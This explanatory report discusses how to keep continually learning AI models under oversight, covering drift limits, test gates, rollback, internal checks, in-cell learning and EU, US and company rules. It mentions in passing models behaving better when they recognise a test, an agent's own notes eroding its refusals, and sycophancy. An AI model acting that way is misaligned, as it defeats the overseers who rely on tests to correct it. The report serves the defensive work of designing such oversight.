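### Measuring distance from the released model

A drift limit requires a model to stay within a certain distance of the version that testers examined. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes that crossing the limit should automatically trigger a new evaluation. Distance between weights is a poor guide to behaviour, as network Q also shows, so a developer may prefer to compare outputs. A common measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

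D = Σ p × ln(p/q)

Here p is the released model's probability of giving a particular output, q is the updated model's, and the sum covers all possible outputs. D is zero if the two models behave identically.

Suppose the released model refuses a harmful request 98% of the time and the updated model refuses it 90% of the time. Then D = 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.90) + 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.10) = 0.05. Suppose also that the released model opened its replies with "Hello" and "Hi" equally often, and the updated one uses "Hello" 90% of the time. D is then 0.51, about ten times as large, though the change is harmless. A limit strict enough to catch the lost refusals would therefore also block many harmless updates. The developer can limit the measurement to safety-related prompts, but the result then depends on which prompts the developer chooses, as in any other test.

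The developer has to keep the released model and run it alongside the updated version on the same prompts, which takes few resources for a single shared model. Deciding how far apart the two versions can safely be is harder, because researchers have no mature theory for setting the limit.

A developer could also apply the limit within each answer, switching to the released model once the updated one diverged too far from it. This would require running both models all the time, and it would tend to discard what the system had learned in the cases where that knowledge made the most difference.

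### Testing each update at a gate

A gate holds an update back until the updated copy passes a set of tests. Suppose the released model refuses 970 of 1,000 harmful test requests and the updated copy refuses 962. The refusal rate has fallen from 97.0% to 96.2%, a loss of 0.8 points. If the testers drew a separate random set of requests for each version, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.970 × 0.030/1,000 + 0.962 × 0.038/1,000) = 0.0081, or 0.81 points

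The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, from a gain of 0.8 points to a loss of 2.4.

Suppose the developer decided in advance to accept a loss of at most 2 points. This update passes if the gate blocks only updates with a measured loss above 2, but fails if the gate requires the whole interval to lie below 2. Under the first rule, an update can pass when the evidence is inconclusive, while under the second, the developer must show that the update is safe enough.

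Testing both versions on the same 1,000 requests gives a more precise answer at no extra cost. Suppose 12 requests changed from refusal to compliance and 4 changed the other way. The standard error is then

√(12 + 4 − 8²/1,000)/1,000 = 0.0040, or 0.40 points

The interval now runs from about 0 to 1.6 points, so the update passes under either rule.

The choice of reference matters even more than the precision of the test. Suppose every later update also costs 0.8 points.

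| Updates so far | Refusals out of 1,000 | Loss since the previous version | Loss since release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 962 | 0.8 points | 0.8 points |
| 2 | 954 | 0.8 points | 1.6 points |
| 3 | 946 | 0.8 points | 2.4 points |
| 10 | 890 | 0.8 points | 8.0 points |

A gate that compares each version with the previous one passes all ten updates, after which the model complies with 110 of the 1,000 harmful requests, up from 30. A gate that compares each version with the released model blocks the third update if it uses the measured loss. If it uses the upper end of the interval, and the changed answers add up in the same way, it blocks the second update, because the loss could be as high as 2.7 points.

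This protection disappears if the developer resets the reference with every major version. Five versions, each allowed to drop 2 points, could lose 10 points in total. A fixed minimum, such as a refusal rate of 95%, would prevent that.

A gate can also let a bad update through by luck. If such an update has a 10% chance of passing, and the developer tries ten slightly different versions of it on fresh sets of requests, the chance that at least one passes is 65%. The developer should record failed attempts and require stronger evidence after each one. A gate also misses any behaviour it doesn't test, including a model's tendency to behave better when it recognizes a test. Its main drawbacks are computing time and delay, which are manageable for one shared model but not for billions of personal ones.

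### Logs and rollback

An update log records what data the model learned from and when, which weights changed, and how the new version did in tests. The log helps investigators trace harm to its cause, but it doesn't prevent the harm. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that when a learning model causes harm, the cause could be the original training, the later learning or a combination of the two. With a log and saved checkpoints, an investigator can repeat the training without a suspicious batch of data and see whether the fault disappears.

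An investigator can find a faulty update quickly if the behaviour changed once and stayed changed. A model that updates every five hours produces 1,752 checkpoints a year. The investigator tests the middle checkpoint, then keeps halving whichever part contains the change, and needs at most 11 tests to find the first bad checkpoint. If the behaviour declined gradually, as in the table above, no single update caused the decline.

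A year of these checkpoints for one model with eight billion weights, stored at two bytes each, would need about 28 terabytes, which a company can easily afford. But if three billion personal assistants each saved a 100-megabyte adapter every night, they would need 300 million gigabytes of storage a night. Logs of users' conversations also create a privacy risk, because they keep the personal data investigators would need.

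Rollback restores an earlier checkpoint, which also erases any useful learning since then. It can't undo what the system has already done, such as sending an email or deleting a file. If an agent has also written notes about its new way of working, the restored model may read them and start behaving the same way again, so the operator has to restore the memory files too. Rollback also depends on somebody noticing the problem. OpenAI recognized the sycophantic GPT-4o within days, but a subtler fault could go unnoticed for months.

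### Checking the mechanisms inside

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares current evaluations to a driving test for a car that rebuilds its engine after passing. It suggests also checking that the internal mechanisms behind a language model's refusals are still intact after each update. If researchers found, say, 50 internal features that produce refusals, software could check those 50 after every batch of training instead of trying thousands of prompts. These checks might also give an earlier warning, because a mechanism could weaken considerably before the model starts failing tests.

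Researchers don't yet have mature tools for checking the internals of a model that keeps learning. Current methods describe the model at one moment, but it could later come to use the same feature for something else. A check on known features could also miss a behaviour that the model has learned to produce through other features. These checks require access to the weights and a lot of preparatory research, though they could take little compute to run afterwards. For now, they can supplement behavioural tests but can't replace them.

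### In-cell learning

In-cell learning, the method by Liu and colleagues that keeps a released 4-bit file unchanged, combines a limit on the weights with an exact form of rollback. It confines each weight w to its cell, the range of values that round to the stored level, by setting

w = a + M × tanh(u)

where a is the stored level, M is the distance from a to the nearer edge of the cell (minus a small margin), and training adjusts u. The function tanh always gives a value between −1 and 1, so w can't leave its cell however large u becomes.

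For example, if the neighbouring levels are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the cell around 0.5 runs from 0.45 to 0.55. With a margin of 1% of the cell's width on each side, M is 0.049. If u = 0.7, the weight becomes 0.5 + 0.049 × 0.604 = 0.53, which still rounds to 0.5.

Liu and colleagues check this by rounding every weight again and comparing the result with the stored file. In their main test, a model with eight billion weights learned six sets of facts one after another while rehearsing the earlier ones. The check found no errors in 6.9 billion weights after any of the six updates, in either of two runs. In two other sequences of the same length, a smaller model kept the same file throughout, and in each, one weight out of 1.4 billion no longer rounded to its stored value after the sixth update.

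The unchanged file has limited room for new knowledge. In four sequences of updates on the smaller model, each update cut the remaining room to between 78 and 85% of what it had been. Liu and colleagues estimate that such a model could learn, over its lifetime, only about 2.3 to 3.4 times what it learned from its first set of facts. A model that runs out of room can hardly learn anything more, but it still passes the file check.

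To make room again, the operator rounds the updated weights to new levels and issues a new file, which Liu and colleagues call a major version. In the main test, the operator had to replace the certified file this way after every second set of facts, and each replacement changed about a third of the stored values. Across five replacements in three runs, the switch itself lowered the average score on four general tests by about 0.8 points.

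The model forgot little but became worse at learning. In the two runs, it kept at least 94.0% and 92.8% of what it had first learned from each earlier set, but its score on a new set fell from 0.761 to 0.376 in one run and from 0.818 to 0.447 in the other. Learning also harmed some general abilities. Over a full sequence, the model's score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell by a total of 13.7 points.

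Liu and colleagues argue their case in eight steps but leave open the last, whether an operator can repeat the cycle without limit. Over nine replacements in one sequence, the levels spread 33% further apart and were still spreading at the end. Running the updated model as efficiently as the original 4-bit one is also an unsolved engineering problem.

The proposal usefully makes the update a separate object that an auditor can identify and an operator can remove. But a certificate would have to cover the model file and the update together, because the update changes the model's answers. The main results also concern facts rather than refusals.

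### Inspecting and deleting what a system has learned

Most of these controls are easier to apply when a model stores what it learns as text instead of in its weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares deleting a harmful document to correcting a reference, and removing a harmful pattern from the weights to brain surgery.

| Task | Text memory | Weight updates |
|---|---|---|
| Find what the system learned about one customer | Search the files | Search the training log, if there is one |
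| Correct a mistake | Edit the entry | Train the model again and check for side effects |
| Delete one lesson | Delete the entry and any notes based on it | Restore an earlier checkpoint and repeat the later training without that lesson |
| Confirm that it has gone | Search again | Ask many questions, which can still miss traces |

Deleting a note may not remove its influence if the system summarizes its own notes. Suppose a customer-service agent records that a customer, Maria, was pleased to get a refund, then writes a general rule to offer refunds early. Deleting every entry that mentions Maria leaves the rule in place. To find the rule, the operator needs a record of which notes each note was based on. A system that works for months may also write more notes than anyone can read. Notes that people do read can look harmless and still make the system less likely to refuse harmful requests,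 as the programming agent's summaries did.

For most products, a sensible compromise is to keep new lessons in text at first and move only some of them into the weights, in batches that have passed testing. Users would benefit from a correction immediately, without waiting for a change to the weights, which is slower and harder to reverse. Early design choices may also be hard to reverse, because once developers have built editing, search and debugging tools around readable notes, a less readable method has to offer a larger advantage before they will switch.

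### Continued learning under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest product rules to high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or forms part of a medical device. Before selling one, the provider has to complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. A substantial modification after that requires a new assessment.

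Under point 23 of the European Commission's *Article 3* text, a change after release is substantial if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Under paragraph 4 of the Commission's *Article 43* text, changes to a high-risk system that continues to learn don't count as substantial if the provider had already determined them at the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

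Recital 128 of the Act, which explains the exception, describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out" and doesn't require the weights to change. That could include an agent that changes its behaviour by writing notes, and perhaps even a liquid network whose hidden state affects its behaviour for months.

A gate is a natural way to use the exception. The provider of a hiring tool could document that the tool will retrain every month, that its accuracy for each group of applicants must stay within 2 points of the original, and that any update outside this limit will not take effect. A vague statement that accuracy may change over time would give applicants little protection, so their protection depends largely on who checks the plan. Under Article 43, providers of hiring tools carry out the assessment themselves, without an outside body, so they would set and approve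 their own limits.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, describes how hard these rules can be to apply. A company might retrain its hiring tool on the latest 12 months of applications and find that accuracy has shifted slightly between demographic groups. It is unclear whether the retraining counts as routine maintenance or a substantial modification. In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on the question.

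A planned update to one system can also cause problems in another. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one system to estimate the risk of surgery and a second to detect patients whose condition worsens afterwards. The second system uses the first one's risk scores to set its alarm threshold. An update that makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients can therefore make the alarms less reliable, even though nobody has changed the alarm system. It is possible that neither system, considered on its own, has undergone a substantial modification.

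When a changed product needs a new assessment, EU product guidance lets the provider skip tests of anything the change didn't affect. This is harder to apply to a neural network than to a machine with a new motor, because updating the network for one task can alter its performance on another.

The Act also covers feedback loops. Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 15* text requires providers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs of a learning system influence its future inputs. For example, a hiring tool that learned only from the people it had recommended would get no data on how the others might have performed. Paragraph 5 requires protection against data poisoning, where an attacker manipulates the training data. The robustness guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has a chapter on systems that continue to learn.

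These requirements don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists individually, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. It left the exception for learning systems unchanged. The postponement doesn't mention the assessment procedure, but there is little to assess until the requirements apply.

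The rules for older systems could exempt some models that keep learning. A high-risk system already on the market when the requirements start to apply has to meet them only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Suppose a company releases a hiring tool in November 2027 and lets it learn from private employers for five years. The tool could change a great deal in that time, but it is unclear whether gradual learning counts as a change in design.

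### Planned changes to medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a similar idea for medical devices. A 2022 law lets manufacturers include a predetermined change control plan when they apply to sell a device. The plan describes the intended changes, their risks, and how the manufacturer will make and test them. If the FDA authorizes the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

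A 2019 FDA discussion paper on software that learns gives the example of a program that monitors patients in intensive care and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the program to reduce false alarms without missing more emergencies. A new version that achieves this is within the plan. If the new version can also predict instability 15 minutes in advance, the manufacturer can't claim that it does so without further review, because the plan didn't include that claim.

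This approach suits a device with one clear purpose. Doctors can find out whether a patient became unstable, so the manufacturer can measure missed emergencies and false alarms directly. A general assistant has no comparable list of correct answers, and its developer can't describe in advance everything it might learn from millions of users.

### Rules for general-purpose models

CERRE also points out that, under the AI Act, a general-purpose system has no conformity assessment unless a company adapts it for a high-risk use, so there is no assessed starting point for judging later changes.

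The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, partly fills this gap for the most capable ones. Signatories agree to update their safety report on a model if they have reason to believe its case for acceptable risk no longer holds, for instance because further training has changed the model's capabilities. For their most capable models, they also agree to update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions. A fixed interval is useful for gradual learning because it doesn't depend on anyone identifying one important change.

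A customer who modifies someone else's model rarely takes on these duties. Commission guidelines from the same month set the indicative threshold for taking them on at one third of the computing power used to train the original model. Fine-tuning on a company's own data would normally use far less, though training well below the threshold can still make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

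California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new covered model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Large developers must also explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial enough to require a new report. The law therefore leaves companies much of the decision about when gradual learning requires one. A developer could assess each update separately and conclude that none was substantial, unless its framework required a comparison with the version in its last report.

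### What triggers a new evaluation at AI companies

The leading companies' safety frameworks have used several kinds of trigger for evaluating a model. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for a full assessment if a model had four times the effective computing power of the last one assessed, a measure that also reflects better training methods, or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, aimed for an evaluation after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. OpenAI's 2025 framework covered new frontier models and any incremental update that brought an unexpectedly large increase in capability. The companies have since revised at least some of these documents, so their current triggers may differ.

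The first two policies would eventually have covered gradual learning, because both included a time limit. OpenAI's would have covered it only after someone noticed that the model had become much more capable. All these triggers focused mainly on capability, so a model that learned no dangerous skills but refused fewer requests each week might not have met any of them. A company could close this gap by limiting how far the refusal rate may fall below that of the last fully tested version, and by giving every test result an expiry date. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative makes a similar recommendation to regulators, who could require each evaluation to state how long it remains valid.
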